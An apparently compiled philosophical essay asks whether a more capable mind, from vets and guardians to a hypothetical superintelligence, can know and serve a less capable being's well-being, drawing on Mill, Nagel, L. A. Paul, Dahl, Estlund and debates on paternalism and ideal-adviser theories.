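# Can a More Capable Mind Serve the Interests of a Less Capable One?

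## What the question asks

Whether a more capable mind can serve the interests of a less capable one is an old question in ethics and medicine and a newer one in artificial intelligence research. It arises whenever one party decides for another: parents for infants, owners and vets for pets, guardians for adults who cannot manage their own affairs, and now software for its users. "More capable" means better at reasoning, predicting and planning over most tasks. It does not imply that the mind is kinder or that its life matters more. "Interests" means well-being, which Roger Crisp's *Well-Being* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as what is good for the one living the life, as distinct from what is beautiful or morally good.

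Some sceptics argue that being cleverer than another creature does not tell you what is good for it. Groll's *Medicine and Well-Being* reports a similar argument about doctors from the medical ethicist Robert Veatch. Veatch argues that medical training gives clinicians no special insight into what is good for their patients, whichever theory of well-being one holds. He concludes that doctors should act as assistants to patients, who pursue their own good by their own judgment.

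The sceptical claim has several versions that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that intelligence is not enough by itself. A stronger version is that the more capable party cannot find out what is good for the other at all, and the strongest is that the less capable being always knows best. The weakest version is hard to deny but settles little. The practical questions are how much ability helps and what else the more capable party needs.

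### Knowing, caring and having the right

People who worry about this question often also worry that the more capable mind will not care about the other's good, or that it has no right to act on what it knows. Both worries are separate from whether it can know what the other needs. A torturer may know precisely what his victim feels and not care about his good, and a doting grandparent may care a great deal and be wrong about what the child needs.

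Researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would care about your good. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* describes the orthogonality thesis of Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, which holds that a mind's intelligence is independent of its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. If they are right, a mind could understand perfectly what is good for you and still not care about it. Critics reply that even humans can reconsider their goals by asking whether those goals are reasonable and morally defensible, so a superintelligence might do the same. This dispute leaves open whether the mind would know what is good for you.

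Qualia Computing's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) offers an answer to both questions. It argues that a superintelligence with a heightened form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel touches they see others receive, would understand your feelings better than you do, and so could not wantonly hurt you. The argument also relies on reasoning. People with the ordinary condition may still fail to act rationally for the well-being of all because their cognitive powers are limited, and a superintelligence would not have those limits. But the claim that it would understand your feelings depends on the added capacity to feel what others feel, so a sceptic could accept the claim and still doubt that reasoning alone would be enough.

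In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund argues that authority does not follow from expertise, and he calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he considers the missing premise that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. If that were so, we would only need to decide whether Catholicism was true to know whether Catholics had a right to rule. Estlund thinks this is plainly wrong, and no more plausible for economists than for Catholics. He holds that a claim to expertise justifies power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim.

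Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, as summarised on the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* page, is that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, propose a weaker rule, that people should use their own reason as much as possible while heeding what the superintelligence has to offer. Both proposals assume that the superintelligence's beliefs are better than ours, which the sceptic doubts for beliefs about what is good for a particular being.

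A case that Groll discusses shows that the three questions are separate. Horace Johnson, a forty-year-old man with diabetes, has gangrene in one toe, and his doctor concludes that he could die unless a surgeon removes the toe. Mr Johnson refuses the surgery, and a psychiatrist finds him eccentric but competent. Groll thinks there is no real doubt about what would be best for Mr Johnson, and nothing in the case suggests that his doctor does not care. The doctor must still respect the refusal because it is a demand, and treating it as one more piece of data about Mr Johnson's welfare would miss the point.

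### A vet, a dog and a month in a crate

Suppose a dog has a painful and dangerous condition. The vet knows which drug will stop the pain, and that surgery followed by a month of strict confinement will probably give the dog another year. This is instrumental knowledge, which is knowledge of how to bring about a given end. She cannot tell from her training whether the extra year is worth the month of confinement to this dog. That would require knowledge of ends, which is knowledge of what matters to or for a particular being, and how much.

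Dogs clearly dislike pain and enjoy company, but how much each of these matters varies from dog to dog and is harder to judge. *Veterinary ethics and companion animal euthanasia* (Arathoon and Van Patter, 2024) cites professional guidelines on animal hospice care, according to which losing mobility may be worse for a dog that loves chasing a ball than for one whose favourite activity is sleeping in the sun. An owner might know which kind of dog theirs is when the vet does not, regardless of whether the owner or the vet is cleverer.

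The question "would the dog accept the month?" may also have no answer. Rollin (2007), in *Ethical Issues in Geriatric Feline Medicine*, argues that animals cannot weigh present misery against future benefit, because that requires a concept of death, a grasp of possible futures and the ability to think "if not this, then that". If so, the dog cannot make this choice. Rollin concludes that an animal has only the quality of its experience, and that vets should resist owners who want to prolong an animal's life however much it suffers.

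That conclusion seems right about the suffering, but it does not quite show that the extra year is worth nothing. The dog cannot foresee twelve months of walks and dinners, but it will enjoy them if they come. If enjoyment is what makes a life good, the vet's longer view lets her judge the dog's good better than the dog can. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, the dog may have no stake in the extra year. *The Use of Chemotherapy to Prolong the Life of Dogs* describes a similar impasse over cancer, in which chemotherapy may lengthen life but may also do harm, palliative care may give good quality of life, and either choice has some justification on an animal-rights view.

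Groll's reply to Veatch narrows the gap between means and ends by pointing out that everyone has some knowledge of ends. A doctor can know as well as anyone that it is better to live without a toe than to die, though this is not a medical finding. Groll grants that clinicians, who often see a patient for only a few minutes, are usually badly placed to know much beyond such things. His reply still counts against the strongest sceptical claim, that outsiders never know what is good for someone. It also suggests that such knowledge comes more from shared human experience than from superior reasoning, and it is unclear how far a very different kind of mind could draw on that source.

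### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Which theory we accept affects who is in a position to know what is in someone's interests.

**Hedonism.** Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured each by its intensity and duration. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked, such as seeming to write a great novel, while you lay plugged in. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want more than experiences. For a hedonist, a being is best placed to know how it feels now, but an outsider with better forecasts may know more about how it will feel next year. The relevant evidence is the being's own reports of its feelings or, where it cannot give them,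 its behaviour and bodily signs.

**Desire theories** hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The simplest version counts present desires, and it has trouble with Crisp's example of a furious adolescent who, for the moment, wants to shoot himself to spite his mother. A later version counts desires about one's life as a whole. Crisp then describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener. So theorists move to informed desires, those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts. Each revision gives other people some authority on what is good for the person. The adolescent knows best what he wants tonight, but somebody who has worked in a kitchen knows things that the monk would need to know. Crisp adds that the person must actually have the desire, so giving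 someone a thing they would want if informed, but do not want, satisfies no desire. The relevant evidence is what a being chooses, what it says it prefers, and what it will give up to get something.

**Objective-list theories** hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person even if that person neither enjoys nor wants them. Perfectionists explain the list by saying that its items perfect human nature. Living a life gives nobody special authority over what belongs on the list. An observer can check whether a life contains friendship, but only reflective judgment supports putting friendship on the list. Crisp points out that the rival theories rest on reflective judgment too, so no experiment can settle which is right. A better reasoner might judge these questions better, at least if argument helps people see what is valuable. Critics find the approach élitist,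 and some theorists answer with a hybrid on which the listed goods benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them. The hybrid makes the person's own response part of the evidence again.

Appleby and Sandøe (2002), in *Philosophical Debate on the Nature of Well-Being*, apply these theories to animal welfare. Which method is suitable depends on the theory. A perfectionist would measure how well an animal's body functions, while someone who thinks the animal's own states of mind are what count would let it rank outcomes or look for distress. A researcher can collect excellent data of one sort and learn little about well-being in the other sense.

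Most philosophers assume that a single account of well-being holds for every being whose life can go well or badly. Others propose different accounts for adults and children, for humans and other animals, or for disabled and non-disabled people. If these others are right, a more capable mind could thoroughly understand what is good for itself and still start from the wrong theory of what is good for a less capable one.

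### Words for deciding on another's behalf

None of the three theories implies a right to interfere. Someone can hold a very elitist view of the good life and still forbid anyone to impose it. Imposing it is called paternalism. Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for paternalism in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for the act is a belief that it will do the person good.

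Soft paternalists permit interference only where a person may not be choosing knowingly and voluntarily. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop him even if he knew the danger. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, warns that writers also use "soft" and "hard" for another distinction, which Dworkin calls weak and strong. Weak paternalists correct only the means people choose, for example by imposing a seatbelt on someone who prefers safety to convenience. Strong paternalists would overrule people's ends too, and make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if they really do prefer the wind in their hair. A weak paternalist needs to know what the person wants and how to achieve it. The sceptic's doubt is strongest against strong paternalists, because they claim to know better than the person what is worth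 wanting.

When someone cannot make a decision, a surrogate decides for them, guided by standards from law and medicine. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) defines substituted judgment as the standard under which the surrogate tries to make the choice the patient would have made if able to decide. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate tries to choose what would most promote the patient's overall well-being. In supported decision-making, the person instead keeps the legal power to decide and chooses others to help.

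The standards can give different answers even when nobody disputes the facts. Groll discusses the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's case of Mrs Rogoff, a proudly independent woman who left written instructions not to prolong her life if she became a burden or could no longer enjoy the life she then had. She now has dementia. She enjoys her days with her housekeeper, cries when her grandchildren leave, and tells them she is scared to die. Should her daughter authorise treatment for a dangerous but curable infection? Even a surrogate with perfect medical foresight would face disagreement about the answer. Ronald Dworkin's view implies that withholding treatment would be best for her, because it honours the values by which she shaped her life and she can no longer form new ones of that kind. Jaworska thinks Mrs Rogoff still has values that count. Jennifer Hawkins argues that a person's good must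 be something she would respond to positively if she were aware of it, and Mrs Rogoff would be terrified if she knew treatment was being withheld.

### What the evidence can test

Several fields provide evidence on the question, each on a different part of it. The table below mentions preference tests, which are experiments in which researchers offer an animal options and record which it chooses or works for.

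| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Whether one being could know another's good, and what that would take | How often anyone manages it |
| Mathematical models | What a decider could infer from behaviour under stated assumptions | Whether real beings fit the assumptions |
| Preference tests | What an animal wants, and whether people guessed correctly | Whether getting it is good for the animal over a lifetime |
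| Surveys of disabled people | Whether outsiders' estimates match the reports of those living the life | What a gap in intelligence would add |
| Tests of predicting choices | How well others know what a person would choose | Whether the choice would be good for that person |
| The record of guardianship | What happens when deciders hold legal power | Whether bad outcomes come from ignorance, indifference or the power itself |
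| AI systems acting for people | Whether better prediction brings better service | How much more capable systems would behave |

Animals offer the widest gap in intelligence, but they also bring other difficulties. PhilPapers' *Animal Well-Being* page lists several: uncertainty about which species are sentient, dispute over whether the capacities animals may lack matter, and the absence of verbal reports. When a person misjudges what a hen wants, the cause might be the hen's different senses and body, or her inability to tell us, rather than the gap in intelligence. Success is more informative, because if careful people can learn what hens want despite these difficulties, a large gap is not an absolute barrier. But that result would not carry over directly to beings who can argue back.

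People with intellectual disabilities are the closest human comparison for a gap in intelligence itself, because they differ in some kinds of reasoning from those who decide for them but share a species, a range of emotions and usually a culture. Many can say what they want. For those who cannot, Arathoon and Van Patter note that carers can attend to facial expression, muscle tone, eye movement and breath. The comparison is still between humans, though, and low expectations and other people's legal power distort the evidence. Begon similarly points out that whoever sets a threshold of competence may build in an existing mistrust of certain groups. A finding that carers misjudge a person with an intellectual disability could reflect that mistrust as easily as any limit on what a carer could know.

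Evidence about physically disabled adults shows what outsiders and experts get wrong when they lack an experience the other person has. It doesn't directly address a gap in intelligence, because physically disabled adults are not less capable minds. Arathoon and Van Patter describe clinicians who assume a patient's quality of life is poor when the patient doesn't experience it that way. When such errors occur between intellectual equals, a lack of intelligence can't be the cause, so more intelligence might not prevent them. A more capable mind could make the same mistake, though it could also avoid it by asking the patient and believing the answer.

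## Philosophical arguments about who can know a being's good

John Stuart Mill gave two answers to this question, and they seem to conflict. In chapter 4 of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. But a passage in *Utilitarianism* (1863) favours the judgement of a more capable outsider. Mill wrote there that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, and that if the pig disagrees, it is because the pig knows only its own side of the question, while the human "knows both sides".

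### Mill on ordinary people and on pigs

The argument in *On Liberty* runs roughly as follows:

1. A person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.
2. That person also cares most about their own well-being. Unless they are strongly attached to the person, other people care very little by comparison.
3. An outsider who interferes has to rely on general assumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and even true ones are easy to misapply to someone whose situation the outsider sees only from outside.
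4. So interference in matters that concern only that person will tend to go wrong, and will do more harm than the person's own mistakes.
5. So the person should be the final judge. Others may offer advice, even unwelcome advice, but they may not compel.

Mill's argument combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about motive, so a reader can reject one and keep the other. Mill put most weight on how badly the public judges when it interferes. He thought that a majority is about as likely to be wrong as right about what is good for other people, and that often it is not considering their good at all. The Puritans, for example, suppressed music, dancing and theatre because they disapproved of them. Mill also limited the argument to adults of ordinary understanding, so it does not cover children or animals.

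The argument in *Utilitarianism* has different premises:

1. The better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it.
2. People who know both kinds of pleasure, and can enjoy both equally, prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, even if it brings them more discontent.
3. A human knows the pleasures of both lives, and the pig knows only its own.
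4. So the human's preference settles which life is better, and the pig's contentment is no evidence against it.

The two arguments can be reconciled because both base authority on experience. The adult in *On Liberty* is the best judge of his own good because he lives the life in question, and the human in *Utilitarianism* can judge between her life and the pig's because she has supposedly experienced both. Intelligence alone is not enough in either argument. If Mill is right, a more capable mind can overrule the pig only if it has had the pig's experience as well as its own.

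Mill's test requires judges who are "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both kinds of pleasure, and it is doubtful that any human has experienced a pig's pleasures. Mill seems to regard eating, sleeping and lying in the sun as pleasures common to both species, but humans enjoy them with human senses and memories, and no human has searched for food with a pig's snout. Instead of finding such judges, he observes that few humans would agree to become a lower animal, which shows the preference of people who have not tried it. He attributes their reluctance mainly to a sense of dignity, which may be a good reason for a human not to become a pig but doesn't show how good a pig's life is for the pig.

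The comparison with the fool is easier to defend, since everyone has been an ignorant child. But the judge may still know less than he thinks. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, has criticised other philosophers for ranking the lives of people with such disabilities without close experience of them.

Mill considers people who have known both higher and lower pleasures and gone back to the lower kind. He replies that they must already have lost the capacity for the higher kind, which is "a very tender plant". This may be true of some of them. But if preferring the lower kind proves that a judge is no longer competent, no judge's testimony could count against Mill's theory. A sceptic could equally say that a lifetime of philosophy kills the capacity for simple pleasures.

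Even if the human can rank the two lives, she still would not know how to make the pig's life go well. Mill himself says that the same rule of life would suit humans and swine only if they had the same sources of pleasure, which he denies. He also says that only those who have felt two pains can decide which is sharper. By that rule, a pig that has slept on both straw and concrete, rather than the farmer, is the competent judge of which is better.

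### What it is like to be a bat

The best-known reason to doubt that a human could know the pig's side comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. His *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) starts from the idea that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Most bats perceive the world by echolocation, shrieking and detecting the echoes, and no human sense works in a similar way. You can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in your mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but that would only tell you what it would be like for *you* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Imagination has to draw on our own experience, which contains nothing like echolocation.

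Greater intelligence would not remove this obstacle. Nagel imagines intelligent Martians who might learn more about the human brain than we ever will and still be unable to conceive of what it is like to be one of us. It helps to be similar enough to the other creature to take up its point of view. He adds that he has no access to the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, and that this person presumably has none to his. Neither is a less capable mind. The barrier comes from their different senses and would remain however intelligent either was.

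Nagel argues in a footnote that even forming a conception of a bat's experience requires taking up the bat's point of view, and that someone who can do so roughly or partially will have a rough or partial conception. He is not claiming that we can know nothing about the inner lives of very different creatures. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and a person who knew what that was like might be able to partly imagine sonar. Nagel also accepts that bats feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust.

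That concession matters for questions about well-being, because someone who finds a bat caught on a wire fence can know that it is in pain and that freeing it will help without knowing exactly how the pain feels to a bat. But she may miss whatever has no human counterpart. If flying by sonar is one of the great pleasures of a bat's life, a human designing an enclosure for bats might provide food and warmth and never think of it. So the argument gives us reason to expect omissions when one kind of creature plans for another, but it does not rule out knowing that many things are good or bad for the other.

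Nagel ends by suggesting that we might develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings who cannot have them. It might explain some of the structure of seeing to a person blind from birth, though he expects any such attempt to reach a limit eventually. A more capable mind might get further with this than we have, but nobody knows how far.

### Judging an experience you have never had

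In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul raises a similar problem within a single life. She argues that you cannot rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. She assumes the standard model of rational choice, in which you weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the act with the highest expected value. Assigning those values is a problem because some experiences are "epistemically transformative", which means you cannot know what they are like until you have had them.

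Paul bases her argument on Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that before Mary leaves the room, she cannot tell whether red will delight or terrify her, so she cannot judge how good seeing it will be. A person who has never had a child is in the same position with parenthood, which may also change what they care about most.

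Applied to parenthood, the argument is this:

1. Before you have your first child, you cannot know what having one will be like for you.
2. If you cannot know what an experience will be like, you cannot rationally judge how good it will be for you.
3. To choose on the basis of what it will be like, you need that judgement.
4. So you cannot rationally choose on that basis, whether you choose to have a child or not.

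Paul's argument, if right, also poses some difficulty for *On Liberty*. People know the parts of their lives they have lived from experience, but they know much less about the parts they haven't, so they make many of their largest decisions without fully knowing what they are choosing.

The claim that you cannot know what having a child will be like rests on the principle that you can know what it is like to do something only if you have done it yourself. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* calls this the knowledge premise. The premise looks too strong if such knowledge comes in degrees. Someone who has brought up a younger brother surely knows something about what parenthood is like, though Paul insists that other people's children are not similar enough.

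The more important reply concerns the step from what an experience is like to how good it is. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that these are different pieces of knowledge. If you have never spent a year in isolation in a maximum-security prison, you do not know what it is like, but you know perfectly well that it would be bad. They describe several ways of finding out:

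- Other people can tell you. If thousands of customers have entered a "mystery closet" at a funfair and every one of them greatly valued the experience, you have excellent evidence that you would too.
- You can watch how others behave. Sparky, a dog on a beach, bounds after a tennis ball with his tail wagging and his ears up, and nobody needs to know what it is like to be a dog to see that he is enjoying himself.
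- You can compare the experience with ones you have had. If salty foods such as anchovies and soy sauce have always revolted you, you will probably dislike Vegemite.

Paul answers part of this by arguing that even if you know Vegemite will taste delicious, you need experience to find out how intense the pleasure will be. She also thinks it would be bizarre for a woman who has always expected motherhood to make her miserable to decide to have a child because of survey results. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, because the woman has learnt something from the surveys about what would satisfy her own preferences. They report that Paul now accepts testimony in cases like the mystery closet and worries mainly about experiences on which people's verdicts vary widely. They agree that these cases are hard, but they attribute the difficulty to the familiar problem of reasoning from messy evidence,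 not to anything special about new experiences.

Dougherty and colleagues seem to be right on the question of whether an experience is good or bad. The worry about intensity is harder to dismiss when the question is *how* good the experience is, and decisions for others often depend on the answer. Sparky's wagging tail shows that he likes the beach, but not whether the beach is worth two hours in a car that makes him sick. He is also an easy case, even though he can't tell us what he feels, because dogs are expressive and people have lived with them for a very long time. A fish can't tell us either, and its enjoyment might be much harder to recognise.

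Paul grants in a footnote to her paper that Mary, with a complete science, might be able to work out which brain states seeing red would cause, and so perhaps which beliefs and desires. She sets this aside because ordinary humans have no such science, but a much more capable mind might have it. If that mind could predict that you would come to love parenthood, and what you would then give up rather than lose your child, it would know most of what it needed to know on a desire theory of well-being. A hedonist would also want to know how strong your feelings would be, and might accept a reliable estimate from behaviour and brain activity. The mind would not need to know how parenthood feels from the inside in either case.

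### Dahl and Estlund on rule by experts

Plato proposed that guardians should rule a state because they have superior knowledge of the general good and how to achieve it. The political scientist Robert Dahl was one of the proposal's most persistent modern critics. *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) has one chapter on guardianship and another criticising it. In an essay adapted from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, Dahl defines guardians as people who understand the public good (moral knowledge), know how to bring it about (instrumental knowledge), and have the ability and will to pursue it, which he calls "virtue".

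The case for guardians relies on comparisons with doctors and pilots, whose greater knowledge we are glad to use. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) concedes that guardians might sincerely give everyone's interests equal weight, and that adults make mistakes about their own interests. But he quotes the adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top", and argues that knowing best how to treat your illness does not give a doctor the power to decide whether you will have the treatment.

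Dahl's central argument is that governing requires choosing between good ends that conflict. Preserving a wilderness, for example, may put miners out of work. Evidence can show how many jobs and how much wilderness are at stake, but not how much of one to give up for the other. Dahl thinks this is also true of personal decisions. So a superb engineer or economist, like the vet with the sick dog, may have no special skill in deciding what their expertise should be used for.

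This argument shows that we cannot infer moral understanding from technical skill. It does not show that the technically skilled lack moral understanding, or that everyone has it equally. Shaveko (2024) addresses this weakness in *The democracy and substantive justice*, arguing that governing well requires virtues and abilities that some people inevitably have more of than others. He even questions the moral basis of universal suffrage. If he is right about the abilities, a mind that reasons better over most tasks might also reason better about ends. We would still need a way to tell whether it did, and Shaveko attributes to Dahl an argument that only the people themselves can say who belongs to an elite.

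Dahl also doubts that guardians would stay devoted to the public good once they had power. Guaranteeing a guardian's benevolence would answer this doubt, but not Estlund's objection that knowing better does not by itself confer authority. Estlund's test of what reasonable people could accept, however, gives little guidance about a dog or a baby, who can neither accept nor reject a guardian but still need somebody to decide for them.

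### The case that people misjudge their own good

The opposing case starts from evidence that people make systematic mistakes about their own interests. Cofnas (2020) describes this evidence in *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum* before adding his own argument. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that Mill's argument assumes people reason and act better than they do. People tend to stay with the default retirement plan even when it was chosen at random. They put off important decisions and give in to temptations they meant to resist.

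Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler therefore recommend "libertarian paternalism." An employer might make the best retirement plan the default, or a cafeteria might put the healthiest food at eye level, but people can still choose something else. On this view, the right default is the one that a fully informed third party would judge most likely to be best for each person. This third party closely resembles the ideal advisers that some theories of well-being rely on.

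The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudges do not go far enough. As Cofnas reports her argument, they still manipulate people and still leave them free to ruin their lives. She would ban cigarettes. Coercion is unpleasant, but so are addiction and being too poor to retire, and she sees no reason not to weigh these against each other. We already restrict people to protect others, and she thinks we should also be willing to restrict them for their own protection. An obvious objection is that legislators have the same biases as everyone else. Conly replies that legislators drafting a cigarette ban are further from the temptation than someone about to smoke.

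Smokers still know their own cravings and circumstances better than any legislator does, but the behavioural evidence undermines Mill's further assumption that people will use this knowledge to choose well. The evidence is most persuasive when people fail to get something they themselves want. A worker who wants a comfortable retirement but never fills in the pension form has made a mistake by his own standards, and an employer who enrols him needs only to know how pensions work.

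A ban on smoking is different because it assumes that, in general, the extra years of life are worth more than the cigarettes. Mill would say such assumptions will be wrong for some people, and Cofnas agrees that a small minority of smokers may understand the risks and correctly judge that smoking serves their goals. Cofnas would still accept a ban, since making exceptions for them would probably cause chaos. The distance Conly describes also has a drawback, because a legislator who feels neither the craving nor the pleasure of smoking may give the pleasure too little weight.

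### Does intelligence make the difference?

Conly insists that her argument does not depend on some people being cleverer than others, but Cofnas thinks it should. The philosopher Daniel Wikler held that managing an ordinary life takes a certain level of ability and that everyone above that level is equally competent to do it. Cofnas replies that many adults find ordinary tasks very hard. In a large American survey of adult literacy, 77 per cent fell below the level needed to reliably use a moderately complicated timetable to work out how long they would wait for a bus. In another study he cites, 51 of 114 patients with diabetes did not know how to respond to signs of low blood sugar.

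Cofnas cites evidence about Scots born in 1921 who took an intelligence test at school. Those who later smoked had scored about the same as those who never did. The dangers of smoking were well known by the 1970s, and smokers who had quit had scored about five points higher on average than those who had not. Cofnas infers that more intelligent people were better at understanding the new information and acting on it. He concludes that coercion may sometimes be the right way to protect less intelligent people from serious errors. For a patient who cannot manage diabetes, he suggests a supervisor with the power to monitor what the patient eats and, if the danger is great enough, to intervene by force.

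Some of this evidence is contested. Cofnas relies in places on Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's *The Bell Curve*, one of the most disputed books on intelligence. A literacy survey also measures schooling as well as reasoning. He answers that income and education usually explain little once researchers control for test scores, but grants that some studies find a separate effect of education.

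Even if we accept all of Cofnas's figures, they are about how well people look after *themselves*. He claims that more intelligent people can also reason better about the interests of others, which is the ability a guardian needs, but none of the studies he cites tests this. The figures also concern means rather than ends. The patient with diabetes presumably wants to keep his sight, and a cleverer person can tell him how, but it does not follow that the cleverer person knows how much worse his life would be without his favourite food.

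Cofnas also considers the worry that his proposals would fall more heavily on some ethnic groups. He replies that paternalistic help is by definition a benefit. But a supervisor who is trying to help may do harm, whatever the attempt is called, and Mill doubted that such attempts would succeed. Still, Cofnas's evidence counts against the view that intelligence is irrelevant to serving a person's interests. Intelligence may help a great deal where people agree on the end and the means are complicated.

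### Arneson's attack on absolute sovereignty

Even if the more capable party does know better, about ends as well as means, the philosopher Joel Feinberg would still object to the use of force. He held that competent adults have a kind of sovereignty over their own lives, so the criminal law must never override a sufficiently voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, considers this the best case anyone has made against hard paternalism, but argues that it fails.

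Arneson bases his argument on the fact that rights protect some things that matter very little. Property rights cover a spare shirt button as well as a house. Similarly, a right against paternalism would rule out a seat belt law as well as a theocracy that dictates every important choice in your life. Arneson says it is "fanaticism" to insist on the right when the interference is slight and the good at stake for the person is enormous. He also points out that Feinberg, who gives the present self authority over the future one, has to side with young people who voluntarily take up smoking, even if they know that older smokers tend to regret it.

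Feinberg could reply that many of the most disastrous choices are not voluntary enough to rule out interference, since he demands a higher standard of voluntariness when the possible harm is grave or irreversible. Arneson therefore needs cases in which the choice meets that standard and interference still seems right, and he thinks there are some. He also thinks the failure of Feinberg's arguments shows, about as definitively as philosophy ever can, that no successful case against hard paternalism exists. That is a lot to infer from the defeat of one opponent, even the best one. Defeating Feinberg also does not rule out a weaker right that usually protects people's choices but gives way when the stakes are high enough.

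Arneson claims only that paternalism can be acceptable and is sometimes required, not that it is generally a good policy. His argument assumes that somebody can recognise the cases where interference would burden a person little and benefit them greatly, but the person affected may be the only one who knows how great the burden would be. If we give up absolute sovereignty, we still have to ask how often outsiders judge such cases correctly. Arneson himself suggests re-examining Mill's arguments about consequences.

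### Which premises evidence can test

Many of the premises in these arguments are claims of fact:

- Mill claimed that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do. Researchers can test part of this by comparing outsiders' estimates and predictions with the person's own answers.
- He also claimed that outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. The record of guardianship is relevant here, and so is Dahl's warning about what power does to the people who hold it.
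- Dougherty and colleagues claim that behaviour can reveal how good an experience is. Preference tests can check people's readings of an animal against its choices.
- Sunstein and Conly need outsiders to make fewer mistakes than the people they protect. Evidence that people misjudge their own good establishes only half of this.
- Cofnas needs it to be true that reasoning ability improves judgements about *other* people's interests. A test would have to compare more and less able judges of the same person, and check whether the abler ones did better about ends as well as means.

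No experiment could show that competent judges have the final say on which pleasures are better, that adults are sovereign over their own lives, or that authority requires more than expertise. These are moral and philosophical claims, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about them.

The arguments of Nagel and Paul can be partly tested. Although nobody can check whether a human has correctly imagined sonar, researchers can check whether someone who has never had an experience can predict what those who have had it will choose, and how much they will give up to repeat or avoid it.

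## Whether an idealised adviser would know a person's good

Suppose the woman in Paul's example, who is deciding whether to have a child, could consult a version of herself who had lived and understood every life open to her. Ideal adviser theories hold that what is good for her is what this better-informed self would want for her.

### From Sidgwick to Railton

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to Mill's competent judges. Henry Sidgwick considered a version in 1874, on which a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. In 1979 Richard Brandt built a form of utilitarianism on the desires of a person's fully informed self. The version that critics usually discuss is Peter Railton's, from 1986. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reaches it by repairing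 the informed-desire theory step by step:

1. Something is good for me if I would want it once I knew all about it. But knowing all about two films does not tell me how watching them would affect me.
2. So my informed self must also have experienced all the lives open to me, understood them, and reasoned well about means. But his wants may no longer suit me. If I am an uneducated labourer and he has learnt to love proving theorems, his desire for a hard theorem has little to do with my good.
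3. Railton therefore asks what my informed self would want *me* to want, when he considers my situation.

Suppose Tom loves simple songs with big choruses, while his adviser has a trained ear and prefers string quartets. At step 2, quartets would be good for Tom, although they bore him. At step 3, the adviser can take Tom's boredom into account and want him to keep enjoying his songs.

The idealised-adviser theory is probably the best one for anyone who thinks a more capable mind can know your good. The adviser started with your tastes and memories and has since learnt more, so he avoids the objection Veatch could make to a doctor, that her training does not tell her what matters to you. The theory also makes his answer right by definition. No such adviser exists, though, so a real doctor or AI could only estimate what he would want, and the estimate could be wrong.

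The philosopher David Enoch asks why a desire theorist should bring in an informed self. We put a new battery in a watch so that it matches the real time. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, every reading would be correct and there would be no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if desires make things good, it is unclear why they need improving. Sobel replies that information shows people what their options would really be like. Careful ice cream tasters cleanse their palates between flavours without assuming that any flavour is the right one to like. This seems a good answer when Tom is choosing between two songs he has not heard, but it is less convincing for ear training, because the training would change the listener.

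### Can one mind compare many lives?

Sobel argued in an earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that the whole approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author, sets out the argument. The argument starts from the claims that nobody can evaluate certain lives without living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. Tom's adviser, for example, cannot train his ear and then find out how the songs sound to someone with an untrained ear.

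The most promising way to give an adviser experience of many lives is to use amnesia. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life alongside many others is very different from living it. The adviser may, for example, remember singing along in the car but no longer be able to tell what was so good about it.

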